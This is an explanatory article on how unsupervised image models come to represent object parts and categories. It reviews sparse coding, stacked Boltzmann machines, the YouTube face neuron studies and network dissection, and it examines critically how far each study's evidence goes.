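# How image models trained without labels form concepts of parts and categories

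## What it means for a model to learn a concept without labels

An image model is a neural network that takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and turns it into other numbers. In the 2010s, researchers usually trained these models with labels. People attached a word such as "dog" or "volcano" to each photograph in a large set, and an algorithm adjusted the network until its outputs matched the words. In unsupervised training, the network receives only the photographs. Researchers who examine it afterwards often find that some part of it responds to faces, wheels or trees, although nobody marked these things in the pictures. It mostly takes experiments to learn how these responses arise, how to find them and how much to infer from them, but the experiments rely on a few terms that the literature uses loosely.

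### The basic terms

A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for an image or part of one. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 small squares and computes a list of 768 numbers, called a patch token, for each square. A unit is one neuron or channel of a network. It has one activation value at each place where the network computes it, so its activations form a map that can be laid over the image.

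A feature is a pattern in the representation that responds to some property of images. It can be a single unit or a direction across many units, meaning a weighted sum of their activations. For example, such a sum might rise whenever an image contains fur, even though no single unit's activation does so reliably. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, are one tool for finding such directions. "Concept" is a stronger term. It means a feature or cluster that tests have shown to respond to a recurring kind of thing across varied images.

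A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit on top of a trained model. To test for the concept of a camera, for example, they freeze the model, run labelled photographs through it, and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w·z + b* is positive when the representation *z* comes from a photograph of a camera and negative otherwise. They use labels only at this stage. High accuracy on new photographs shows that a flat boundary in the representation separates cameras from other things, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that boundary.

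Unsupervised training means training on images without human labels or captions. Here the term includes self-supervised training, in which the training task is derived from the images themselves. The usual reason for using it, given by Graves and Clancy (2019) in *Unsupervised learning*, is that a network that only has to produce one word per image is likely to discard whatever the word does not require, such as the background.

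### Training tasks, and why captions count as labels

Without labels, a model needs another training task, and there are four main kinds. The first is reconstruction, in which the model compresses an image into a short representation and rebuilds the pixels from it. The second is view matching, in which the algorithm crops one photograph or shifts its colours to make two versions, and trains the model to give both the same output. In self-distillation, the variant of view matching used by the DINO models, a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the target output. The third task hides patches of the image and has the model predict either their pixels or the representation that another copy of the network computes for them. Predicting the representation means the model doesn't have to reproduce fine texture. The fourth task is generating images. A generative adversarial network (GAN)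 trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while a diffusion model learns to remove noise. The choice of task affects what the model learns. Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, trained versions of most of these on the same video collection for the same 80,000 updates. They found that the DINOv2 method, which combines view matching with hidden patches, gave the best overall results, but they limit that ranking to small training budgets.

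Models that learn from captions fall outside the definition. The best known is CLIP, which trains on photographs paired with text and pulls each picture's representation towards that of its text. The word "camera" in captions acts as a loose label, because it links photographs of a folding camera and a plastic compact that have few pixels in common. Usage varies, and *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) lists CLIP as an extension of contrastive self-supervised learning. But a test of whether categories can come from images alone has to exclude models trained with text.

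Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, measured what captions add to training. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and for the same number of passes. Linear probes on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, did about equally well with the two models, getting 65.8 percent correct with CLIP and 66.4 percent with DINO. CLIP was better at telling car models apart, scoring 74.7 percent to DINO's 54.1. In pairs of pictures on which the two models disagreed sharply, CLIP had grouped by type of object or by text visible in the image, and DINO more by colour and style. Some of these differences may shrink in larger models, since *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that image-only models of up to 7 billion parameters reached CLIP's level on a wide range of benchmarks when both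 kinds were trained on the same data.

### How parts and wholes can come out of co-occurrence

An example with invented numbers shows why a model that has never been given the word "camera" would come to represent cameras. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 photographs in a collection show a camera. A lens is visible in 90 of those 100 photographs and in 10 of the other 900. A shutter button is visible in 80 of the 100 and in 9 of the other 900.

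| | Photographs | Lens visible | Button visible | Both visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera present | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| No camera | 900 | 10 | 9 | about 0.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 89 | about 72 |

If lenses and buttons appeared independently, about 1,000 × 0.100 × 0.089 ≈ 9 photographs would show both. The last column instead assumes that they appear independently within two groups, photographs with a camera and photographs without one. Then 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 camera photographs show both, and almost none of the others do. This is about eight times as many as independence would predict, and a single hidden variable, whether a camera is present, explains the whole excess.

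Suppose the part of the picture where the button might be is hidden, and a model must predict it. With no other information, the best estimate of the chance of a button is 8.9 percent. A visible lens raises it to 72 percent. If the model can infer from the rest of the picture that a camera is present, the chance is 80 percent, and also seeing the lens doesn't change it. With only two parts, a model could do nearly as well by storing the association between lens and button. The hidden variable "camera" becomes more useful as the number of parts grows, because six parts form 15 pairs but need only six links to "camera". This is also why the variable helps a model that must compress its images. The same reasoning applies to the parts themselves. A metal ring, dark glass and a curved highlight often appear together, and "lens" summarizes them compactly.

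*Learning visual groups from co-occurrences in space and time* (Isola, Zoran and colleagues, 2015) traces this idea to Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1985 that the brain discovers structure through "suspicious coincidences" of this kind. Isola and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 pairs of small patches from photographs, half of them neighbours in a picture and half from random places in the collection, to predict which pairs were neighbours. They then used its output on neighbouring patches to guess whether both lay on the same object. This gave an average precision of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for a network they trained directly on object labels.

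With patches 17 pixels across, the network had mostly learned that neighbouring patches tend to share a colour. Simply comparing the two patches' colours also gave a score of 0.80, and when Isola and colleagues removed the colour from one patch of each pair, the network's average output fell from 0.82 to 0.38. A second network, which learned to predict whether two holiday photos were taken within 11 metres of each other, depended much less on colour and was fairly good at judging whether two photos showed the same kind of place (0.79). So co-occurrence produces groupings that people recognise, but a network will rely on a simple cue when one is available.

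Theory explains more clearly why there should be levels, but only for artificial data. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, study strings generated by a hidden tree. A symbol at the top expands into a few symbols below it, each of those expands in turn, and the learner receives only the bottom row. Each symbol can expand in *m* different ways, all with the same statistical relations to the surrounding symbols, so a learner can group these expansions by context without ever observing the symbol they came from. In the camera example, the fronts of a folding camera and a compact look different, but both appear with straps, tripods and a hand at eye height.

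The amount of data a learner needs depends on what it predicts. For a tree *L* levels deep, the number of examples needed grows as *m* to the power *L* + 1 if the learner predicts the visible symbols, but only as *m*³, whatever the depth, if it predicts its own representations of the hidden parts. With *m* = 8 and *L* = 5, the first number is about 500 times the second, ignoring constants. In earlier work on similar data, *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025), Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues found that diffusion models learn small-scale features first and need more data to learn larger ones. A model trained on a moderate amount of data produces output that is coherent locally but not as a whole.

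Korchinski and colleagues note that unsupervised learning can recover all the intermediate symbols in the tree but not the topmost one, because nothing in the data shows which of the top-level expansions belong together. Objects in photographs usually have some context, such as a table or a photographer near a camera, but the result is still a reason to expect whole-image categories to be harder to learn without labels than parts are. Even where co-occurrence implies a hidden variable, nothing guarantees that it matches the English word we would use. "Camera" and "product photograph" might fit the same co-occurrence counts, and there is a formal proof that data alone do not determine the representation.

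A model can also learn from co-occurrence only among things that photographs show. Few photographs show a camera's shutter, because in most cameras it is inside the body. If someone found a feature that seemed to represent the shutter, it would probably track the release button, or the corner of the camera and the finger around it. Räz (2022) argues more generally in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* that the images that activate a unit give at most part of a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, and leave its meaning open. For example, the region that activates an "airplane" unit also fits the description "a tube with wings". Matching units automatically against a fixed list of labels doesn't solve this problem, because the right label may not be on the list.

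### Four claims behind one sentence

"The model has learned cameras" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one often does duty for another.

The weakest standard is that some feature correlates with cameras, so that its activation is higher on average when a camera is in the picture. A feature that detects only lenses would easily meet this standard in the invented collection, where lenses appear in 90 percent of camera photographs and about 1 percent of the rest. Published thresholds can be lenient too. Network dissection, a widely used method, compares the region where a unit is most active with the region a person has outlined, and scores the unit by dividing their overlap by their combined area. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the method's inventors accepted a unit as a detector at a score of 0.04, and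 that even the best examples they displayed reached only about 0.30.

Selectivity is a stricter criterion, which requires the feature to respond to cameras and to little else. Measured selectivity depends heavily on what else is in the test set. Of the 100 photographs that set off the lens detector, 90 contain a camera. If 200 photographs of portholes and washing-machine doors were added and the detector responded to all of them, the share would drop to 30 percent without any change in the model. The lack of a selective unit is only weak evidence that a model has not learned the concept, since the information may be spread over many units. Freiesleben cites experiments in which training that discouraged selective units left a classifier as accurate as before or even improved it.

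A feature generalises if it responds to new instances of its concept. For a camera feature, these might include a make of camera that was absent from training, a drawing of a camera, or a camera at the bottom of a pond. New photographs from the original collection are a weaker test because they share its settings and its photographers' habits. Freiesleben takes the success of transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, as evidence that networks pick up patterns that hold beyond their first data set. I think this is evidence about the representation as a whole, though, and doesn't show that any one feature generalises.

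The last claim is that the model uses the feature. Neither correlations nor probes can establish this, so researchers have to intervene, usually by ablation, which means switching the feature off and checking what changes in the output. In one set of ablations that Freiesleben discusses, removing units reduced a classifier's performance on the affected class by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 units that matched "airplane" in another network would do only minor harm. That inference could be wrong if many units carry the same information, because the network can then do without any one of them, but losing all of them at once may be far worse.

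A further difficulty with models trained without labels is deciding what counts as their output. An image generator produces pictures, so a missing camera is easy to see. A view-matching model produces only a representation, so researchers have to measure a feature's effect on the model's training task or on a probe placed on top. If they use a probe, it is partly the probe that uses the feature.

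### When a feature deserves the name of concept

Philosophers and psychologists mostly require something of concepts that none of these tests measures. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. "Recombinable" draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which says that someone who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. Sorting things into categories is not enough. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, as Shea notes, and they can do so without any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. On this view, a feature could pass all four tests and still be more like the ability to hear a phoneme than like a concept.

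López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, deliberately uses a less demanding standard. He adopts a "deflated" notion from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, under which a network need only learn to represent a category of objects that nobody supplied to it. He starts with networks that recognise or generate scenes such as kitchens and bedrooms. Their training includes no information about the objects in a scene, yet researchers found units in them for beds, tables and trees. People working separately, with no list of options, looked at the image regions that activated a unit most strongly and named the same category. Designers build some knowledge into a network, for example that an object may appear anywhere in the picture, but none of it is specific to beds or trees. The same architecture learns to represent tables when trained on kitchens and trees when trained on parks, so the categories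 must come from the images. López-Rubio concludes that many of them are universal and do not derive from grammar.

Part of this evidence is too weak for the conclusion. The recognising networks were trained with scene labels, and detecting beds helps a network tell bedrooms from kitchens. Only the generators, which were GANs, trained without labels, and even then a person had gathered the set of kitchens. "Universal" is also a strong word for units that had to pass a human filter before they were counted, because that filter would have excluded any unit for a regularity that people have no name for.

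Freiesleben, who discusses the paper, raises a different point. For him, a part of a model represents a concept only if two conditions hold: it is active when instances of the concept are present, and deleting or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. López-Rubio defines a unit's category as the set of images that push its activation over a threshold, which covers the first condition but not the second. Under this definition, a porthole that pushes the camera unit over its threshold belongs to the unit's category, so the unit can never be wrong. A concept of cameras must allow for mistaking a porthole for a camera. Freiesleben's second condition partly allows for such mistakes, because it ties the feature to a role in prediction that it can perform badly.

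The objection applies most strongly to the networks trained with scene labels. López-Rubio has evidence of the second kind for the generators. In a model that generated conference rooms, switching off about 20 of the 512 units in a layer, one after another, made curtains progressively rarer but didn't change how often other objects appeared. Freiesleben himself calls this line of work a strong step and expects unsupervised and generative models to be better candidates for representing concepts than classifiers are.

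## From edges to a cat detector, 2009 to 2012

For more than a decade from the mid-1990s, networks that trained on photographs without labels mostly learned to detect edges. Between 2009 and 2012, three studies that Andrew Ng of Stanford University co-wrote reported units that responded to object parts, to faces and to cats. The main changes were more layers and many more pictures. The later studies also had to address a doubt about how much information about the categories a person had already supplied in the first study by choosing the photographs.

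### Edges from a sparse code

Many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to a short bar or edge at one place, one angle and one scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that such cells are an economical way to describe natural scenes. Their model treats a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

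*I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)*

The patterns *φ* are the same for every patch, while the weights *a* change from one patch to the next. Training looks for patterns that keep two quantities low: the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum, and a penalty on the weights. One version of the penalty adds up log(1 + *a*²) over all the patterns. This favours descriptions that use few patterns. A single pattern with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 0.69, while two patterns with weights of 0.71 each, which have the same total energy, have a penalty of 0.81.

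Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches 16 pixels across from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns had become short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. Principal components analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the patterns accounting for most of the variation in a set of patches, instead produced patterns that spread over the whole patch. These patterns looked the same when computed from random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photographs. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas an edge is an arrangement of many pixels at once.

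Real photographs come with no list of the correct patterns, so Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered them. They left open whether the same approach could explain cells at later stages of the visual pathway, which respond in more complicated ways. A single layer that covers 16 pixels might represent a piece of a lens's rim, but not a whole lens in a large photograph, let alone a camera.

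### Parts from stacked layers

In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) built further layers on top of edge detectors. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which consists of input values and on-off hidden units and assigns a probability to every combination of the two. Training adjusts the connections to make the training images more probable. Calculating these adjustments exactly is intractable, so they used a standard approximation. In the convolutional version, all the units in a group apply the same small filter at different places, so a filter for vertical edges works anywhere in the picture.

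They trained the layers one at a time. Once the first layer was trained, they froze its weights, ran the images through it and used its activations as training data for the second layer, then did the same for the third. Between layers, a pooling step shrinks the activation map. It divides the map into small blocks, allows at most one unit in each block to be on, and passes up only whether any unit is on. For example, if one of the four units in a block receives a signal of 2 and the others receive 0, that unit is on with a probability of 0.65 and the whole block is off with a probability of 0.09. Because of pooling, the next layer covers a larger area of the picture and is unaffected by small shifts.

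On natural scenes, the first layer learned edges, and many second-layer filters responded to contours, corners and angles. Training again required a sparsity constraint, which kept each group's average activation close to a small target. Without it, the first layer failed to learn oriented edges.

To study object parts, Lee and colleagues used Caltech 101, a collection of photographs sorted by category. They kept the first layer they had trained on natural scenes and trained two more layers on up to 100 photographs from a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. The 40 filters in the second layer came to match parts of the object, and the 24 filters in the third combined these parts into larger arrangements. They report similar results for most of the other categories.

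To measure how specific the features were, they took three networks, one trained on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars, and tested how well each individual feature separated its network's category from the other two. Lowering a feature's threshold selects more of the right images but usually more of the wrong ones too. Precision is the share of selected images that are right, and recall is the share of all the right images that are selected. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect detector, and would be about a third for a feature unrelated to the category if the three categories were equally common.

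| Network trained on | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The features became more specific with each layer. Lee and colleagues called the photographs unlabelled because nobody had marked where the object was. In the journal version, *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) stated more narrowly that the network learned parts without being given the objects' positions. A person had still selected the face images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) count this as a degree of supervision, because the images were aligned, similar, and all from one selected category.

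The invented camera collection shows why the choice of photographs matters. Lenses and shutter buttons appeared together more often than chance would predict only because some photographs showed a camera and others did not. Among the 100 camera photographs alone, the two parts appear independently. A network trained on those 100 could learn what lenses and buttons look like and how they usually sit relative to each other, but nothing in them would lead it to represent "camera" as something that can be present or absent. The choice of photographs also makes the high third-layer scores less surprising, since a network whose upper layers have trained only on faces will fit faces better than motorbikes.

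A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained the upper layers on a mixture of cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes, so the category varied from picture to picture. The second layer learned some parts specific to one category and others shared by several, and the third layer's features were more specific to one kind of object. They measured this by how uncertain the category remained when a feature was strongly active, and that uncertainty fell from layer to layer. This is better evidence that categories can emerge without labels, although choosing clean photographs of only four kinds of object had already done most of the sorting.

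Lee and colleagues also blacked out the left half of some face photographs. When information flowed only upwards through the network, the second layer barely responded to the blacked-out half. When the third layer could also influence the second, the second layer's units for face parts became active there too. So the higher features had a role in what the network inferred, which a correlation alone could not show. But the researchers give only selected examples and no score, and in 2011 they described the result as a proof of concept.

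### Ten million video frames

To avoid sorted photographs, Le and colleagues took one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Faces were common in these frames but did not dominate them. When the researchers ran an off-the-shelf face detector on 100,000 random patches from the frames, it found faces in fewer than 3 percent.

Their network has nine layers, arranged in three stages with the same structure. The first layer in each stage applies filters that each cover a small region of the layer below. The second pools neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squared responses. The third subtracts the average activity of the surrounding units and divides by the strength of that activity, so that responses depend on local contrast rather than overall brightness. Unlike the 2009 network, this one does not share filters between places in the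 image, and it has about 1 billion adjustable parameters. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

For an input *x*, each stage contributes two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

*‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)*

The filters *W₁* turn the input into a list of responses, and a second set of weights, *W₂*, reconstructs the input from them. The first term is the squared error of this reconstruction, so minimizing it keeps the filters from discarding information.

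The second term adds up the outputs of the pools. *Hⱼ* specifies which filters belong to pool *j* and stays fixed during training. The number *ε* is a small constant, and *λ*, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, sets the term's weight. Suppose two filters respond to an image with values of 3 and 4. In different pools, they add 3 + 4 = 7 to the sum, but in the same pool they add only √(9 + 16) = 5. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making filters in the same pool active on the same images. If the filters in a pool respond to slightly different versions of one pattern, the pool's output stays fairly steady when the input changes from one to another. The term also keeps the number of active pools low, much as the 1996 penalty did for single patterns.

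Neither term refers to faces or any other category. For the second and third stages, *x* is the output of the stage below. The three stages were trained together on the sum of their objectives. This also differs from the 2009 network, in which each layer was fully trained before training began on the next.

### The face neuron and its controls

Le and colleagues then searched the trained network for a neuron that could serve as a face detector. Their test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset and the rest were random objects from ImageNet. For each neuron, they placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and used each threshold to divide the images into faces and non-faces. A neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold. They ran the same procedure on several alternatives, and later repeated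 it with sets of human bodies and cat faces that had the same proportion of positive images.

| Percent correct | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron, same network with random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| K-means clustering | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
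| Three-layer autoencoder | 72.3 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Best neuron, no contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best neuron, images with detected faces removed from training | 72.5 | – | – |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

For bodies and cats, the paper also gives 76.8 and 74.6 percent in another place, a difference too small to matter.

With 81.7 percent accuracy, the best neuron made about 6,770 mistakes on the 37,000 test images. The best linear filter made about 9,600, and always answering "no" would give 13,026, one for every face. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the neuron's mistakes were missed faces and how many were false alarms. It missed more than half of the faces if every mistake was a missed face, or responded to more than a quarter of the other images if every mistake was a false alarm. The activations that Le and colleagues plot suggest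 some of each, with faces tending to fall above zero and other images below it.

The linear filter was a simple baseline made from a single image patch. The researchers cut 100,000 random patches from the training frames, measured how closely each one matched every test image, and kept the patch that best separated faces from other things. It reached 74 percent accuracy, which suggests that the test faces were fairly uniform in size and position. The trained neuron beat it by 7.7 points, with similar leads for bodies and cats, a real but modest advantage for a network with a billion parameters.

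Le and colleagues also used labels to choose the neuron. Nothing in the network itself marks it as the one for faces, so finding it required a set of images that people had already sorted into faces and non-faces. The reported score comes from the same images that they used to choose the neuron and its threshold, and picking the best of many candidates inflates a score somewhat. The network with random weights gives an idea of how much, because its best neuron, chosen the same way, reached only 67.0 percent. Selection therefore can't account for most of the result.

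In the most informative control, Le and colleagues used a face detector to remove every training frame in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, slightly below the linear filter. So the high score depends on training with frames that contain faces, though not necessarily on the faces themselves, because removing those frames also removed the hair, shoulders and clothes in them. The remaining lead over random weights could come from faces that the detector missed or from more general features that help a little.

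Another weakness is that the faces and the other images came from different collections, so any consistent difference in framing or background could have helped the neuron. The cat test has the same weakness, because the cat photographs also came from a separate collection. The body test is better because Le and colleagues drew both the bodies and the backgrounds from one set of pedestrian photographs, and the best neuron still beat the linear filter by more than 8 points. One advantage of using outside collections is that none of the test sets consisted of YouTube frames, so the neurons had to work on pictures from a different source than their training images.

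Two further checks suggest that the neuron responds to faces. The 48 test images that activated it most were faces. Le and colleagues also used optimisation to construct the input that would activate it most, and the result looked like a face. The neuron kept responding when they enlarged, shifted or turned faces, although they tested only ten faces for each kind of change and plotted the average response.

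None of these experiments shows that the network uses the neuron. Le and colleagues did not switch it off to see whether the network would reconstruct faces less accurately, an ablation of the kind researchers later ran on image generators. They did show that the representation as a whole is useful. They trained a network without labels on YouTube and ImageNet images, then continued training it with labels to sort ImageNet photographs into about 22,000 categories. It got 15.8 percent right, compared with 9.3 percent for the best earlier method. But the same network without the unsupervised stage already reached 13.6 percent, so that stage accounts for only about a third of the improvement. The labelled training also changed all the weights, so the result is only weak evidence about the face neuron itself.

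### Faces that nobody framed

People filming video tend to point the camera at faces and keep them in view, so they may have done some of the selecting that was explicit in the Caltech photographs. In 2012 Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, removed most of this framing. They took thumbnails from 1.4 million YouTube videos, converted them to grey, and cut out 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels at random places and scales. Most patches showed clutter or a fragment of something, and they estimated that far fewer than 0.1 percent contained a well-framed face.

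Their algorithm was also much simpler. It alternates between two kinds of clustering. The first, a variant of K-means, describes each patch by a single filter multiplied by one number, which is the sparsest possible code. The second collects similar filters into groups, and a group's output is the strongest response among its members. To form a group, the algorithm starts with one filter and adds any other that is close enough to a filter already in the group. So a filter for a face slightly to the left can be linked through one for a face in the middle to one for a face to the right, even if the left and right filters have little in common pixel by pixel. A limit on the group's width keeps the chain from growing indefinitely.

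Coates and colleagues first applied this to squares of 8 by 8 pixels, with 16 squares to a patch. They learned 6,400 filters and 128 groups, so 128 × 16 = 2,048 numbers described each patch. They then clustered these descriptions into 150,000 second-layer features and grouped those as well. The whole run took three days on 240 processor cores.

They tested single features as face detectors on labelled images, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A handful worked well, and the best scored 0.86. When they learned features directly from whole patches, without the intermediate layer, the best scored only 0.64, even though the training data had a higher share of faces. On the full data, such features scored about 0.45. They also fitted a linear classifier to the pixels of half the labelled images, and it scored 0.77, still below the best feature learned without labels. This classifier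 is a harder test than the linear filter of Le and colleagues, which was the best of many random patches, because it was fitted using labels.

One of the final groups contained only face filters, at several positions and sizes. It scored 0.80 on the labelled images. The training patches that activated the group most strongly were almost all faces, and they varied more in position and scale than those that activated any single filter. Coates and colleagues think 0.80 may understate the group's quality, since the labelled images seem to vary less.

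This experiment makes it unlikely that framing was the main source of the face features. Coates and colleagues conclude that almost any method of this type would find such features at a large enough scale. Two quite different algorithms found them, which supports this conclusion, but both used YouTube images and combined sparse filters with pooling. Coates and colleagues also looked only for faces, because faces were the most common object in their data, and they needed labels to pick out the good features from the 150,000. They describe capturing more kinds of object as an unsolved problem. Le and colleagues added cats and bodies, but these are also common on YouTube, so neither study shows whether a rarer object, such as a camera, would get its own feature.

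### Layer-by-layer learning in 2026

Most later work on unsupervised training updates all the layers of a network together towards a single goal. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, returned to training one layer at a time to test how much a network could learn from the statistics of images alone. Each of their network's 11 layers applies nine fixed filters, eight of which detect edges at different angles, and then compresses the results with PCA, keeping only the combinations that vary most from image to image. The edge detectors that Olshausen and Field had to learn are therefore built in, and PCA, which had failed to produce them in 1996, only has to combine their outputs. They trained the network on 10,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and some objects.

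Passi and colleagues tested the last layer with human participants. From a million images, they collected those that activated each channel most and least. Participants saw 24 images from one end of this range and had to say which of two other sets matched them, one from the same end and one from the opposite end. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants chose correctly 87 percent of the time for the trained network, 68 percent for the same network without training, and 96 percent for a network trained with labels on a million images. When the researchers applied PCA only to the last layer and left the others untrained, accuracy was 60 percent, so the result depends on learning at every level.

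Passi and colleagues avoided one weakness of the 2012 studies by testing the 50 channels with the highest variance, rather than using labels to search for channels that matched a category. But participants could match the sets by colour or texture without recognising any object, and the images at the two extremes provide little evidence of how a channel responds to the vast majority in between. The photographs also came from ImageNet, which people had assembled by category, so the objection to Caltech 101 also applies here, though less strongly.

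Passi and colleagues froze the first five layers after the unsupervised stage and trained the rest with labels. The network classified images almost as well as one in which every layer could change. Freezing five random layers instead caused a large drop in accuracy. The early and middle layers could learn largely without labels, but the later layers still needed labels for the network to classify well, and the researchers don't claim that unsupervised learning is enough by itself.

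## Units for trees and doors in an image generator

The studies of 2009 to 2012 started with a category, such as faces, and searched a network for a unit that responded to it. In 2017, *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, started with the units instead, comparing every unit in a layer with 1,197 labels that ranged from colours and textures to whole scenes. A year later, several of the same researchers applied the method to image generators trained without labels. They also switched units off and on to see how the pictures changed.

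### Matching a unit to a label

The labels come from Broden, a set of photographs that Bau and colleagues put together from existing datasets. In most of the photographs, people had outlined the objects, parts and materials. A unit in a convolutional network produces a coarse activation map for each photograph, perhaps 13 by 13 values. The researchers collect the unit's values from all the photographs and set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent exceed. They then enlarge each map to the size of its photograph and mark the area above the threshold.

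Next they compare the marked area with the area that has a given label. Across the whole set, they count the pixels in both areas and divide by the number in at least one. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap. They repeat the calculation for every label, give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

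In an invented example, a unit is tested on 1,000 photographs of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in all. The threshold marks the highest 0.5 percent, or 50,000 pixels. The outlined lenses cover 60,000 pixels, and 22,000 of those are in the marked area. Together the two areas cover 50,000 + 60,000 − 22,000 = 88,000 pixels, so the IoU is 22,000 / 88,000 = 0.25. The table adds two other labels and a looser threshold that marks the highest 1 percent, or 100,000 pixels.

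| Label | Outlined pixels | Overlap at 0.5% | IoU at 0.5% | Overlap at 1% | IoU at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 60,000 | 22,000 | 0.25 | 30,000 | 0.23 |
| Camera | 200,000 | 30,000 | 0.14 | 65,000 | 0.28 |
| Clock | 40,000 | 6,000 | 0.07 | 8,000 | 0.06 |

The same unit counts as a lens unit with the first threshold and a camera unit with the second. A fixed threshold also limits the score for anything large. Even if all 50,000 marked pixels lay on cameras, the IoU for "camera" would be only 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25. To reach the pass mark of 0.04, which Freiesleben criticises, about 4,200 of the 50,000 marked pixels would have to fall on lenses, while a unit unrelated to lenses would put about 300 there by chance. Bau and colleagues report that changing the pass mark changes the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank.

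Online workers checked the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained to classify scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 percent of the labels as good descriptions, compared with 91 percent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks these units down by type. Raters confirmed a written description for 194 of the 256 units in the last layer: 114 for objects, 16 for parts, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. In the first layer, 55 of the 57 confirmed descriptions were of colours or textures.

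To test whether single units are special, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, a rotation of the representation that loses no information. The number of distinct labels with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. But after they retrained the layers above, the network classified scenes about as well from the mixtures (51.7 percent) as from the original units (51.9 percent). So the original units match more labels than random mixtures do, but the network did not need most of those matches to classify scenes. A count of detectors measures only how closely the information lines up with single units.

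### Networks trained with labels and without

Bau and colleagues used these counts to compare versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks. Some were trained with scene or object labels, and ten others by self-supervision, for example by putting the shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order, restoring colour to a grey picture, or predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. Training with labels for 365 kinds of scene produced the largest number of distinct detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The researchers plot the counts for these networks without listing the numbers, but give the IoU of some of the best detectors.

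| Self-supervised task | Best texture or colour detector | Best object or part detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting sound | chequered, 0.102 | car, 0.063; head, 0.061 |
| Solving puzzles | perforated, 0.085 | head, 0.091; sky, 0.069 |
| Restoring colour | dotted, 0.140 | head, 0.056; sky, 0.048 |
| Tracking in video | chequered, 0.167 | grass, 0.120 |

Several of the object scores are only just above 0.04. The network that restored colour had almost no colour detectors, since it saw only grey pictures. The researchers suggest that units learn to represent whatever the training task requires. Guessing the colour of a surface may take little more than recognising its texture. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions and found many object detectors in it, which fits the view that captions work as labels.

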